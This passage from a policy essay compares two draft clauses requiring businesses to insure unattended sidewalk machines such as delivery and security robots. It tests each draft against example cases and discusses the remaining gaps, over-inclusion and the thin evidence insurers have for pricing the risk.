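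| Machine | Should the duty apply? | First draft | Revised draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery robot, 60 kg | Yes | No, because it weighs 132 pounds | Yes |
| Powered wheelchair | No | No | No |
| Toy truck | No | No | No |
| Robot mower | Yes, on the sidewalk | No, because it carries no goods | Yes |
| Remotely driven cart | Yes | No, because a person steers it | Yes |
| Security robot | Yes | No, because it carries no goods | Yes |

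The first draft gives the right result for only two of the six machines, the two that need no insurance. It misses the delivery robot because Washington's weight limit sensibly keeps heavy robots off the sidewalk but also takes them out of the definition that triggers the duty to insure. A business that illegally sends out a 60 kg robot breaks the permit rules, but the clause does not require it to insure the robot. Maximum weights and speeds belong in the conditions for using a sidewalk, where breaking them does not cancel the duty to insure.

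The security robot is the most serious omission. In 2016, one weighing about 300 pounds knocked down a toddler at a Californian shopping centre. South Korea's law covers such machines. Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment bill for the Intelligent Robot Development and Distribution Promotion Act* describes the law as setting conditions for outdoor robots used in sectors such as delivery and surveillance.

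The revision replaces the list of robot features with a description of the situation, and adds several of the other techniques:

> 1. A business must insure its liability for injury or property damage that its unattended machine causes in a place where the public may walk, including by stopping or blocking the way.
> 2. An "unattended machine" is a powered machine that moves over the ground with nobody riding it or walking beside it in control, whether software or a distant person steers it.
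> 3. The duty does not apply to a machine that weighs less than 5 kg fully loaded, or to one that already needs motor insurance.
> 4. The policy must provide at least $1 million for each accident. A term about the machine's software, controller, condition, load or location does not reduce what the insurer owes an injured person. The insurer may recover the payment from a business that broke the policy's terms.
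> 5. The department may by regulation change the weight limit and the minimum sum insured, with a year's notice. The exemption for light machines ends after five years unless the legislature renews it.

The revised clause does not use the words "robot" or "AI". It needs no exemption for wheelchairs, because somebody is riding the wheelchair. Exempting wheelchairs by name would have created a new error, because an airport's empty wheelchairs that drove themselves back to the check-in desk would have escaped the duty even if one knocked a traveller over. Those wheelchairs behave exactly like delivery robots.

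The clause still makes errors when the facts of the cases change slightly. It misses a homeowner's mower that wanders onto the sidewalk and cuts a child's foot, because no business operates it. Extending the duty to households would correct that, but it would also cover heavy toys and force the owners of thousands of mowers that never leave the garden to prove they are insured. The clause also misses a 4.5 kg robot that trips an elderly man on a staircase, because the robot is below the weight threshold, and it misses the security robot when it patrols a locked building site where a child has climbed the fence.

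The clause is also over-inclusive. A museum that lets remote visitors tour its galleries through a 6 kg screen on wheels would need $1 million of cover. The burden is probably small, since the museum's ordinary liability policy may already meet the duty. But its insurer could no longer rely on an AI exclusion against somebody the screen injured, and might charge more as a result.

A business could also try to avoid the duty by paying somebody to walk beside the robot with a stop button. Whether that person is "in control" would depend on what the button does and how many robots they are watching. A regulator could settle this with guidance, but would have to revise it as companies changed their working practices.

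The remaining gaps in payment have little to do with the definition. If the courier company's video link freezes and the cart hits a pedestrian, the insurer may owe nothing, as with a remotely driven car. Closing that gap would require strict liability or a rule that the insurer pays first. If the company ignored the clause and bought no policy, the pedestrian would need a guarantee fund, which the draft does not create.

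Insurers have little evidence for pricing either version. ROBOTIS's *Avoiding obstacles and slowing down with AI eyes* reports that the company's GAEMI robot made more than 2,400 deliveries from May to early July of one year without an accident. If accidents happen independently, a robot that averaged one per 800 deliveries would still have about a 5% chance of such a record. The revised clause's figures of 5 kg and $1 million are guesses with similarly little evidence behind them, and a department with the power to change them would have to start by collecting accident reports. Washington already requires operators to report injuries, and larger property damage, to the local police within 48 hours.
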